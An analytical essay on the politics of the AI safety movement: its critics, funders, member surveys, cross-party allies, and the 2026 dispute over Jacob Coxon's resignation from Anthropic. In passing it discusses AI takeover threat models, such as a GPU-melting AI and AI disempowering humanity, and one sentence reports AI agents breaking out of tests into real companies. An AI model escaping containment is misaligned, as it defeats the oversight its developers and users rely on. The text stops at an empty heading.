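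One reader thought the paper poorly argued because it tried to cover too much, and asked what "tried to prevent" meant in practice. The answer isn't in the post, so the accusation is hard to assess. The same reader argued that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of a wrong argument if believing it would cause harm. Several others objected, and one said this would give funders a "huge and dictatorial responsibility". The argument for reducing reach is a clear example of what worried Cremer and Kemp, though it came from a commenter and not from a donor.

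In 2024 a revised version of the paper, by Cremer and Kemp, appeared as a chapter of the academic collection *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

### Ngo on structural power-seeking

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He did not mean that its members were selfish or that their plans were wrong. His examples were raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, trying to control what values AI systems have, preferring to hire people who worry about AI, keeping research secret and recruiting students.

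Every advocacy group needs some power, but Ngo thought AI safety sought more than most, for three reasons. Its members tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and power helps to get results. They feel an urgent responsibility, and many believe the rest of the world will act too late without a central plan. The community also focuses on elites with similar motives. He thought this focus arose partly because the movement was new, partly because the risks were abstract, and partly because of a "founder effect", in which a group keeps the habits of the few people who started it.

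Ngo warned that outsiders judge a group by the power it gains, because they cannot check its motives. He listed several kinds of backlash, including attacks on billionaire philanthropy and a new movement for open-source AI. He advised members to inform the public, to help prevent anyone from gaining too much power, and to value general competence in officials over agreement about AI. Above all, he wanted them to stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because anyone with that job will want to control everyone who might spoil it.

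### Objections to Ngo

Readers on LessWrong doubted Ngo's comparison with other groups. One asked whether AI safety really sought more power than the Fabian Society or the Sierra Club, and whether reorganising society around ecology was a smaller ambition than making AI companies take alignment seriously. Ngo replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups, not all. Neither had measured anything, so his three reasons may plausibly explain the movement's behaviour, but they don't prove that the behaviour is unusual.

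Others complained that Ngo had not mentioned that he worked for OpenAI. The company was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology in history, and many of the efforts Ngo described as power-seeking were attempts to restrain companies like it. One reader compared him to a tobacco company's employee advising anti-smoking campaigners. His job was a good reason to check his examples for bias, but it doesn't make them false. Ngo added a disclaimer and a note that AI companies also seek power. According to the podcast Manifold, he has since resigned from OpenAI, where he worked on the governance team.

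Another member rejected the idea of a single community. This member saw no shared base of power, because Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, cannot get grants from Open Philanthropy. Ngo answered that an Episcopalian would not sway an outsider by explaining how little he had in common with the Baptists. Both have a point, because a grant-maker does not control a group it refuses to fund, but the two may still ask a government for similar rules.

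The sharpest exchange was about MIRI's old hope for a safe AI just powerful enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. The usual example was an AI that melts the world's GPUs, though Yudkowsky said this particular plan would not work. One critic said that a private group doing this would be committing something like terrorism, and would then have to resist its own government. A defender replied that discussing what the owner of such an AI should do is very different from planning to do it, and that MIRI never meant to replace governments or run the world.

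The defender's distinction is important, but it doesn't remove the problem of consent. Anyone who destroyed every advanced chip on Earth would be overruling every parliament on a matter of great importance, even if they did nothing further. The later treaty is a large improvement in this respect, because governments would have to agree to it.

Will Aldred, an effective altruist, drew the opposite lesson from Ngo's argument and thought the movement should get better at winning power struggles. A later commenter on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought its advice was largely irrelevant, because American politics would polarise the issue as soon as voters cared about it, however modestly the movement behaved.

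### The call for sociopolitical thinking

*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out their ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and looked for a few very large successes. In the third, which is the current one, their actions affect national politics, where a large impact can easily be harmful.

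Ngo used environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for obstructing nuclear power and so making climate change worse. AI safety could fail in a similar way if, for example, a campaign to centralise control over AI made it easier for an AI, or a few people, to seize that control. Ngo wanted the movement's members to study the deep forces that move societies. He also wanted AI regulation to have checks and balances as strong as a constitution's, instead of one agency with a veto.

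Commenters noticed that Ngo's advice reflected his own politics. One said that he treated deregulation and hostility to environmentalism as much less controversial than they are. Ngo had promised prizes of roughly $2,000 to $5,000 for essays on the movement's mistakes, and the same commenter feared that he would be paying people to agree with him. Ngo called this a fair complaint and said it was why he had not yet announced the prizes. He also backed down from describing Elon Musk as a champion of decentralised AI, conceding that Musk would probably try to centralise power once he could.

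The exchange shows how hard his advice would be to follow. A group that thinks about society will reveal its members' political assumptions, giving people who disagree something to argue with. That is still better than leaving those assumptions unstated.

### Palladium's critique of the strategy

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor 2025, Palladium magazine) describes the movement as good at gaining power and bad at using it. Landau-Taylor argues that the movement inspired technologists to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and would be immensely powerful. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether publicity might have this effect. Both thought it entirely plausible, but neither seemed very interested. He expects the movement to repeat the mistake with governments, which will hear that AI is all-important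 and start military programmes to develop it.

Landau-Taylor also claims that members of the movement once believed they were especially fit to govern AI. The rationalists hoped that mental training would make them extremely competent at everything, and set up the Center for Applied Rationality to develop the training. They gave up this hope by about 2017. Effective altruists thought they were unusually benevolent, until the police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, their second-largest donor, for fraud in 2022.

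If Landau-Taylor is right, the early movement held a mild form of technocracy, and the rationalist version of it came from Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. But he quotes no founder who said that rationalists should rule, and wanting to think clearly and teach others to do so is compatible with democracy.

He argues that slowing AI down makes sense only for people who expect to be in charge later, because American institutions are getting worse and a delay would hand the problem to a less competent government. Readers on LessWrong answered that he had misunderstood the purpose of a delay. They said most people who want more time want it for alignment research, which builds on earlier results even while governments decline. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* added that dangerous AI would probably do lesser damage first,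 and slower development would leave more time to learn from it.

These answers refute the claim that only the power-hungry could want a delay. LessWrong readers also said that most of the policy groups he named were working for transparency, safety research and international agreements, not a pause. His account of the past withstood criticism better. The member who shared the article disagreed with much of it but called it the best sociological account of the movement he had seen.

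### Money, posts and the funders' politics

Cremer and Kemp and Landau-Taylor both list grants that gave the movement access to policymakers and companies.

| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, at its start | $10 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme | $25 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Setting up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million |
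| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND Corporation's work on AI governance, 2023 | $10.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Small AI policy organisations, 2024 | About $15 million |

By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

Some grants brought direct influence. The grant to OpenAI gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on the company's board. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, which advises the American government, could decide how to spend its grant. He is a long-time effective altruist who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Landau-Taylor says that the small policy organisations give activists a stable career, and that they increasingly help to write AI laws, especially for American states.

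Lobbying of this kind is legal and common, and companies with far more money do it too. But it is a poor way for legislators to find out what the public wants. A legislator who consults three institutes may not realise that one foundation pays for all of them.

The donors do not share a political programme. Musk helped to end American aid programmes, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation has funded work to reduce the number of Americans in prison, and Thiel opposes international regulation of AI, so party politics explains little about why they gave to AI safety. But they are all very rich people from the technology business. Cremer and Kemp find the field's ideas close to the "Californian Ideology", a 1995 label for Silicon Valley's mixture of free-market economics and faith in technology.

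### Why the movement worked through elites

The founders' beliefs are one possible explanation. People who think that most human reasoning is badly flawed, as Yudkowsky did, may turn to a few careful thinkers before they turn to voters. Close-knit institutions could then preserve the habit. The forums, career advice and prizes that Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied reach students and researchers much more readily than the general public.

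The movement's small size explains at least as much. In 2011 Yudkowsky's institute had four full-time employees, enough for a few conversations with donors and scientists but not for a mass campaign. The subject also sounded absurd to most people before ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky assumed that a ban would have no popular support.

The movement recruited mathematicians and programmers because alignment is a technical problem, but that doesn't explain the grants to think tanks. Nor does it explain why so few people asked the public how much risk was acceptable, since that question requires no mathematics.

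The movement's turn towards the public helps to distinguish between these explanations. PauseAI, which organises protests, holds open meetings for new members. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a popular book calling for a halt, and the publication Transformer has run an article called *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Yudkowsky and Soares changed course once research had failed and the public seemed receptive, though both still had doubts about government. If the founders had avoided the public because they believed in rule by experts, they should have gone on avoiding it. The change fits small numbers and low expectations better than a principled objection to democracy.

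A public campaign doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, though. They want citizens to help choose the policy, whereas a campaign asks citizens to support one already chosen. MIRI's technical staff drafted the treaty, and the public's role would be to press governments to sign it.

### Consent and the four claims

The claim about the founders' beliefs has some support. Bostrom's papers do contain the values that Cremer and Kemp describe, and early rationalists probably had too much faith in their own judgement. Neither amounts to rejecting democracy, and the evidence that they thought themselves fit to govern comes mainly from a hostile critic.

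The case that the founders' political views shaped the movement is stronger here than in the disputes over neoreaction and eugenics. Bostrom's definitions affected which futures the field counted as disasters, and the field's reluctance to stop AI fits his view that stagnation would be a disaster. The movement's reliance on elites is weaker evidence, because its small size and the public's indifference would have led to much the same strategy anyway.

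Critics of current proposals make a good case that the movement decides for others without their consent. The charge applies more to private plans for a decisive AI, and to grants that few voters know about, than to a public campaign for a law.

All of these critics see some value in the movement's warnings despite its faults. Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophe vital, and Ngo hopes that more people will join the coalition. Even Landau-Taylor, who sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, thinks the arguments about its dangers are strong enough to justify technical research.

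## What surveys and cross-party allies show

Thousands of people in the communities around AI safety have answered survey questions about their politics, though critics of the movement usually quote its founders. Effective altruists lean heavily left, and readers of LessWrong are split mainly between liberals and libertarians. Strong limits on AI also have supporters far outside these communities, including Senator Bernie Sanders and speakers at a conference of American nationalists. If people with such different politics want similar limits, the founders' politics may explain less than critics suppose.

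### What members call themselves

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents in 2024. About 70 per cent placed themselves on the left and 4.5 per cent on the right. Another 7.3 per cent chose "libertarian", which was a separate answer.

Respondents to LessWrong's surveys choose the political label they most identify with. The 2022 results fit the site's libertarian reputation best. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 33.9 per cent called themselves libertarians and 27.3 per cent liberals, but only 186 people took part. Liberals came first in the next two surveys.

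Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, mostly side with the Democrats. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares their answers from 2025 with those of the American public in 2024. It finds that 65 per cent of the readers were Democrats and 10 per cent were Republicans, compared with 28 per cent and 26 per cent of the public. Its author relied heavily on AI-written code and warns people to be suspicious of the results. In *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), Alexander reports that 7.4 per cent of respondents had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3 per cent a year earlier.

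In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists, almost all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 55 per cent of the researchers and 80 per cent of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. The two groups together included six conservatives.

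| Respondents | Number | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | Position from left to right, or libertarian | 70% left-leaning, 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right-leaning |
| LessWrong, 2022 | 186 | Closest label, with room to write in another | 33.9% libertarian, 27.3% liberal, 16.4% social democrat, 1.8% reactionary |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 | Closest label from a list | 32.3% liberal, 25.2% libertarian, 22.3% social democrat, 1.2% reactionary |
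| LessWrong, 2024 | 279 | Closest label from a list | 36.4% liberal, 27.5% libertarian, 17.8% social democrat, 1.2% reactionary |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 5,975 | Party affiliation | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican, 3% independent, 22% other |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | Political identity | 55% progressive, 4 people conservative |
| Effective altruists in AE Studio's survey, 2024 | About 250 | Political identity | 80% progressive, 2 people conservative |

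LessWrong has an unusually large share of libertarians. In a survey of 1,803 philosophers, 13.4 per cent leaned towards libertarianism, about half the share on LessWrong. The LessWrong survey offered different options, so the comparison is rough.

### Whether the mix has changed

Effective altruists have moved towards the centre-left. The share who chose "centre-left" has grown steadily since the surveys began asking about politics in 2014, while the share who chose "left" fell between 2022 and 2024. The libertarian share is smaller than in the early years but has barely changed recently.

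One reader suspected that leftists had quit the movement over its scandals. The survey team checked by following individuals from one survey to the next. Of the 228 people on the left whom it could trace, 61 had moved to the centre-left and one had become a libertarian. The team lost track of 77 per cent of the left, 73 per cent of the centre-left and 72 per cent of the libertarians, so there is little sign that leftists in particular quit.

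The apparent fall in libertarians on LessWrong is probably not real. Even if the 2022 respondents had been a random sample, the libertarian figure would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is larger than the drop by 2024. The organiser also changed the question after 2022, when people could write in their own label. He suspected that the write-in option had split the other camps and left libertarians in first place.

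Members have also disagreed about whether rationalists have moved to the right. One thought they had shifted slightly over the years, citing more links to right-wing writers and more talk in favour of free markets. Another replied that the typical rationalist already had strong libertarian sympathies ten years earlier, and that the share of liberals in the surveys looked steady. The survey figures fit the second view better. The share of reactionaries, at least, fell from about 2.5 per cent of respondents in 2012 to 1.2 per cent in 2024.

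### Who answers, and what the labels miss

Everyone who answered these surveys volunteered. The EA Survey's team says nobody knows the movement's true make-up, and suspects that its survey misses less committed members. LessWrong's survey fell from 3,083 responses in 2016 to 279 in 2024, and the people who still fill it in may be unusual.

Most respondents also don't work on AI safety. Among Astral Codex Ten's readers, 43 per cent were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35 per cent were not very or not at all worried. AE Studio found that effective altruists considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk. Its sample of researchers is more useful, since 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

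Even a perfect survey of staff would leave out the founders and funders. A left-wing researcher can spend years on an agenda that a libertarian wrote and a billionaire paid for. The surveys also started late. LessWrong's first was in 2009, six years after Yudkowsky's institute had begun to turn towards alignment.

Surveys correct the mistake of judging a community by its loudest members. Alexander had the impression that his commenters always demanded harsher punishment for criminals, but when he surveyed his readers, 86 per cent wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence. Anyone relying on the comments would have badly misjudged the readers' politics, and much of the evidence about neoreactionaries on these blogs comes from comments.

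A left-right scale is also a poor measure of how much people trust the state, which matters more for AI policy than party does. LessWrong's respondents in 2022 leaned towards open immigration and a basic income, but also slightly lower taxes and a lower minimum wage. In 2023 the survey included the statement "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits." The average answer was 2.0 on what was apparently a five-point scale of agreement. If a quarter of those who answered were libertarians, as in the survey as a whole, and all of them gave the lowest score, the others would still have averaged only about 2.3. Liberals and social democrats on the site evidently shared much of the libertarians' doubt about government.

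This is better evidence for the founders' influence than the number of libertarians is. Yudkowsky distrusted government because of its record of incompetence, a judgement that Democratic voters can share. His writing reached these people. In 2023, 38 per cent said they had read all or nearly all of his main series of essays, and his Harry Potter novel brought in more members than any other source. But many Americans distrust their government without having read Yudkowsky. Comparing the answers of people who had read all his essays with those of people who had read none would help to show whether his writing contributed to their distrust.

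AE Studio's survey scored people on "liberty", which covers personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to private wealth. Alignment researchers scored higher than effective altruists. More than 60 per cent of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and of all the personality and moral scores in AE Studio's statistical model, liberty best predicted who did. So political values probably affect what individual researchers want. But the model included only measures of temperament and moral values, and a researcher's estimate of the danger might have predicted the answer much better.

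Some of the researchers also complained in written comments that a few thought leaders had too much influence over a small, insular field. These complaints support the general claim that founders can shape such a field, but they don't show whether the founders passed on their politics along with their research ideas.

### Why libertarians who want regulation seem so pessimistic

A LessWrong post on why libertarians advocate AI regulation observed that these libertarians tend to be more pessimistic about humanity's chances than other supporters of regulation. A commenter pointed out that this pattern could appear even if politics had no effect on pessimism. Alternatively, libertarianism might make people more pessimistic about AI, perhaps because they expect governments to fail.

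The reason is Berkson's bias, a statistical effect that can link two unrelated traits within a group when both affect who gets into it. Libertarians usually dislike regulation, so one who asks for it must have a stronger reason than other people would need, such as expecting a catastrophe.

In this invented example, half of the libertarians and half of the others are pessimists, so politics and pessimism are unrelated.

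| Group | People | Share who ask for regulation | People who ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian pessimists | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Libertarian optimists | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Other pessimists | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Other optimists | 100 | 60% | 60 |

Among the people who ask for regulation, 50 of the 60 libertarians (83 per cent) are pessimists, compared with 90 of the 150 others (60 per cent). Someone who met only these campaigners would conclude that libertarians are more pessimistic than other people, although the table is based on the assumption that they are not.

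The post's author accepted that this could be part of the explanation, but thought the pattern also held among people in AI safety generally, whether or not they called for regulation. Joining AI safety is itself a kind of selection, though, which weakens that argument. A libertarian who is only mildly worried about AI may stay out of a field that often calls for government action. A proper test would require surveying people who were not selected, even partly, for their politics or their views on AI risk.

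Yudkowsky is a libertarian and a pessimist who campaigns for a ban. Because of Berkson's bias, even finding several more people like him would be weak evidence that libertarian politics produced the fear of AI.

### Sanders, the national conservatives and the scientists

Bernie Sanders is a democratic socialist, but he wants much the same thing as Yudkowsky. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

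*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the American government. Sanders has also called for a treaty, which he compares in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* to the nuclear arms control that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated. Yudkowsky also looks to the history of nuclear weapons.

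Opposition on the American right is just as strong in tone, but its aims vary more. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, closed the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 by comparing AI to "a bottomless pit". In remarks quoted in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, he said he didn't want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Senator Josh Hawley told the same conference that AI threatened the liberty of the common man. In the extracts his office published in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), he worries about unemployment, chatbots that harm children, and transhumanists who want to go beyond the human condition, but doesn't mention extinction.

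Hawley's proposals are different too. He asked for technical standards to protect minors and suggested checking chatbot users' ages. According to Responsible Statecraft, he and Senator Marsha Blackburn have introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking. Before Sanders announced the ban, the magazine described him as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk.

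LessWrong members argued over whether to work with the national conservatives. One said the national conservatives' reasons didn't matter as long as they wanted to stop AGI. Another doubted that nationalists, some of whom want the United States to leave the United Nations, would ever support joint control of computing power with China. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants MIRI's treaty, and it suggests that politics affects which remedy people choose more than whether they see a danger.

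The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The requirement for public buy-in matters to critics who complain that the movement makes decisions for everyone else.

Support for a halt also comes from outside Western politics. At a panel that Sanders hosted, transcribed by Pekingnology, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi agreed that development of superintelligence should stop, saying nobody yet has a practical way to keep it safe enough.

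The comparison is evidence against a simple version of the claim that the founders' political views shaped the movement. A socialist senator has come closer to supporting the ban the founders now demand than most libertarians have, and Peter Thiel, who shares much of Yudkowsky's distrust of the state, rejects it. Fear of superintelligence seems to explain support for a ban much better than views about government do.

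### What the allies may have borrowed

These people did not all reach their conclusions independently. Where they relied on the same sources, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those sources.

Sanders has drawn openly on the movement's work. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders's office (2026) drafted a bill to halt the building of AI data centres. The draft quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, along with the prohibition that Hinton and Bengio supported, which came from another statement the institute organised. When Sanders first spoke about losing control of AI, he credited "very, very knowledgeable people", one of whom he had met that day, according to *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*. *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, written by a fellow panellist, praises him for speaking publicly about extinction.

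A British legislator who also wants to ban superintelligence told colleagues that the country needed to "take back control". The slogan comes from the campaign to leave the European Union, but the proposal closely resembles Sanders's. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

At the National Conservatism Conference, a conservative psychology professor who also posts on the Effective Altruism Forum called for a global shutdown of superintelligence. He said that researchers had studied the risk of extinction for twenty years, but that many people seemed oddly unconcerned when he raised it. He therefore spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He was giving a conservative audience conservative reasons to support a policy that Yudkowsky had proposed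 on other grounds.

The founders' ideas have influenced even the form of Sanders's bill. A socialist who worried only about oligarchs might have proposed public ownership of AI companies. A permanent ban makes more sense if superintelligence would be dangerous whoever owned it, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued for years. That argument is about machines, so Sanders could adopt it without adopting any of Yudkowsky's politics.

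The way the founders describe the danger may still be partly political. They usually set humanity as a whole against a machine, which makes conflicts between people, such as those between owners and workers, seem less important. Sanders, a socialist, and Hawley, a conservative Republican, both include those conflicts in their warnings about AI. This suggests that people can fear AI without ignoring such conflicts, and that the founders leave them out partly because of their outlook. The danger itself may also be part of the reason, since conflicts over ownership would hardly matter if everyone died.

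Hawley is the least likely of these allies to have taken his views from the founders, because he regards transhumanism, which led Yudkowsky and Bostrom to AI, as part of the threat. But he fears different things than they do and proposes different laws, so he adds little support to their particular warning.

### The four claims after the comparison

Surveys of members refute the charge that the communities around AI safety are mostly right-wing or neoreactionary, but they cannot establish what Yudkowsky or Bostrom believed.

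The evidence suggests that the founders influenced some of the movement's political views but did not give it a party programme. More LessWrong readers share Yudkowsky's low opinion of government than share his libertarian label, and researchers' views on liberty help to predict whether they support a pause. However, people with very different politics also support strict limits on AI. These new allies seem to have adopted the founders' account of the danger but brought most of the politics themselves.

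Broad support also weakens the charge that present proposals are authoritarian. Elected politicians are now proposing bans through the ordinary legislative process, which is hard to describe as rejecting democracy. Hinton and Bengio's condition of public support would help secure consent. But a ban would be just as coercive, and a popular law can still give inspectors too much power.

Agreement among a socialist, nationalists and Chinese scientists makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as the product of one ideology. Their agreement would add more credibility if fewer of them had learned about the danger from the movement.

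## The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within a day. Reporters then learned that he had spent time among the rationalists, and the argument over the founders' politics, previously confined mostly to blogs and academic papers, reached the White House. His critics ask whether the public should trust a warning from someone who came out of the founders' movement, though he was a small child when Yudkowsky founded his institute and is not responsible for what the founders believed.

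### A warning that colleagues supported

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He complained that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He said Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were racing to build the technology first because they thought any rival would be less careful. He believed preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

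Two Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The conservative outlet The Daily Wire quotes a part of his post in which he called the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

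Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Because Amodei then published a plan to keep building, paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts.

In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

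### What critics inferred from the rationalists

Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, had known of the rationalists and effective altruists for a while but had felt little need to learn about them. The alarm over AI made the subject more pressing, because he kept noticing how prominent they were in the field. One of his latest examples was a profile saying that Coxon had spent his formative years in rationalist circles in London. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Marshall calls the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas". It gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI belong to that world, but he says the absurdity of their ideas doesn't show that AI is fine.

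How much a person's idea should give others pause depends on the idea and on what the person is trusted to do. Someone who thinks that trillions of unborn people matter more than everyone now alive can still report accurately what a model did in a test, but is a less obvious choice to decide how much risk the living should accept.

Duncan is more worried about how closely these people are connected. He describes a "social scene" of friends, colleagues and funders whose members staff the laboratories, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what AI safety means. He doesn't think they are a secret society. His last chapter is called "Who checks the checkers", and the obvious answer is someone outside this small circle of friends.

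Duncan's best illustration is a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people sang and listened to readings about the possible end of humanity. The audience included employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it. The organiser's voice broke as he told them he didn't think humanity would survive.

The ceremony supports Duncan's point about closeness, because it must be harder to doubt a forecast that one's friends have set to music. It also counts against the theory that the fear is a sales pitch, because these people were grieving together nine months before Coxon's post, which suggests that their fear was sincere.

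If Duncan is right, the laboratories need inspectors from outside the scene. They need them even more if the danger is real, because a friendly inspector might miss something that kills people. Duncan's history also covers Curtis Yarvin, but this argument for independent inspectors does not depend on Yarvin's writing.

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) also objects to the inspectors' qualifications. Greenwood imagines an America that sidelined its aviation engineers when consumer drones arrived, and instead paid graduates and bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones at people. These researchers go to the same parties as the drone companies' staff. When a drone hits a passenger jet, they call the collision trivial compared with the threat from dogs.

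The joke about dogs growing thumbs is unfair in one respect, because AI agents have already broken out of tests and into real companies. Greenwood's point about experience is better, since people who have spent their careers investigating crashes know things about regulation that alignment researchers mostly don't. The public also worries about jobs, scams and data centres, which the best-funded safety organisations tend to neglect. A regulator could hire crash investigators and study those harms without giving up work on extinction risk.

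### The charge of an organised campaign

Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who once directed research at Yudkowsky's institute, at first believed Coxon's story. In Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he argues instead that Coxon already feared AI when he joined the industry, and then timed his exit for maximum effect with help from a network of effective altruists.

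Goertzel's evidence is mostly biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, has for years encouraged people to join the AI laboratories and change them from within.

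If this is right, Coxon did not start out untroubled and then discover something terrible at work, contrary to one popular version of the story, and his fear is weaker evidence about what the laboratories contain. But someone who joins a company because he is worried can still find good reasons there to be more worried. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and Goertzel has little evidence about the timing except that it was convenient.

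*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes posts by Parker Thayer, a researcher who looked at who spread the warning. Officers of three groups that favour restrictions on AI had shared it within fifteen minutes. According to Thayer, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn to all three groups or their affiliates, including more than $2.5 million for one of them. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also investors in Anthropic. Thayer saw "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI, and Elon Musk replied that it was a "psy op".

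The grants are public record, but a more ordinary explanation fits them equally well. People who campaign about AI risk follow the same accounts and would share a resignation like this within minutes. Since a few donors fund much of the field, almost any three people who shared it early would have a donor in common. To tell whether the sharing was planned or habitual, Thayer would need to compare this case with earlier resignations that nobody suspects were staged.

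*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a web forum copy of a post by the publication Pirate Wires, cites unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with the announcement. Coxon had denied working with any third party. Hiring help with interviews is ordinary, but if his denial was false, that would be a reason to trust him less on other matters.

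### The White House joins in

According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, President Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His adviser David Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) had earlier reported a similar claim by Sacks, that Open Philanthropy had funded a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. The foundation answered that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about the risks.

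Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration's memes in September 2026 cast effective altruists as the enemy. In an essay on technofascism, Nathalie Maréchal had already attributed similar beliefs to the people now in power. Critics on opposite sides were therefore each associating the movement with the other side.

If Thayer's evidence held up, it would show that somebody had organised the publicity. Trump concludes from much the same suspicion that the danger is a hoax, which doesn't follow. Even Peter Thiel argued more carefully than that in his lectures on the Antichrist, because he had accepted that the technologies were dangerous.

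Others on the right avoided the mistake. The Daily Wire called the resignation "an op" but said the concerns "still should be taken seriously". It also counted three Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, among the 22 governors and members of Congress who responded by calling for regulation.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X with the help of AI tools and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Much of the activity came from accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and political groups that oppose regulation, among them the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston concludes that the accusation of a paid campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

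His method favors that conclusion because he searched for particular attacks and then studied dozens of accounts that promoted them. He therefore cannot say what share of all critics had ties to industry. He also found active critics with no known ties, including a few on the left who think the fear of AI is industry hype. Replying that the other side also runs a campaign does not rebut the charge that one's own side does.

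### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

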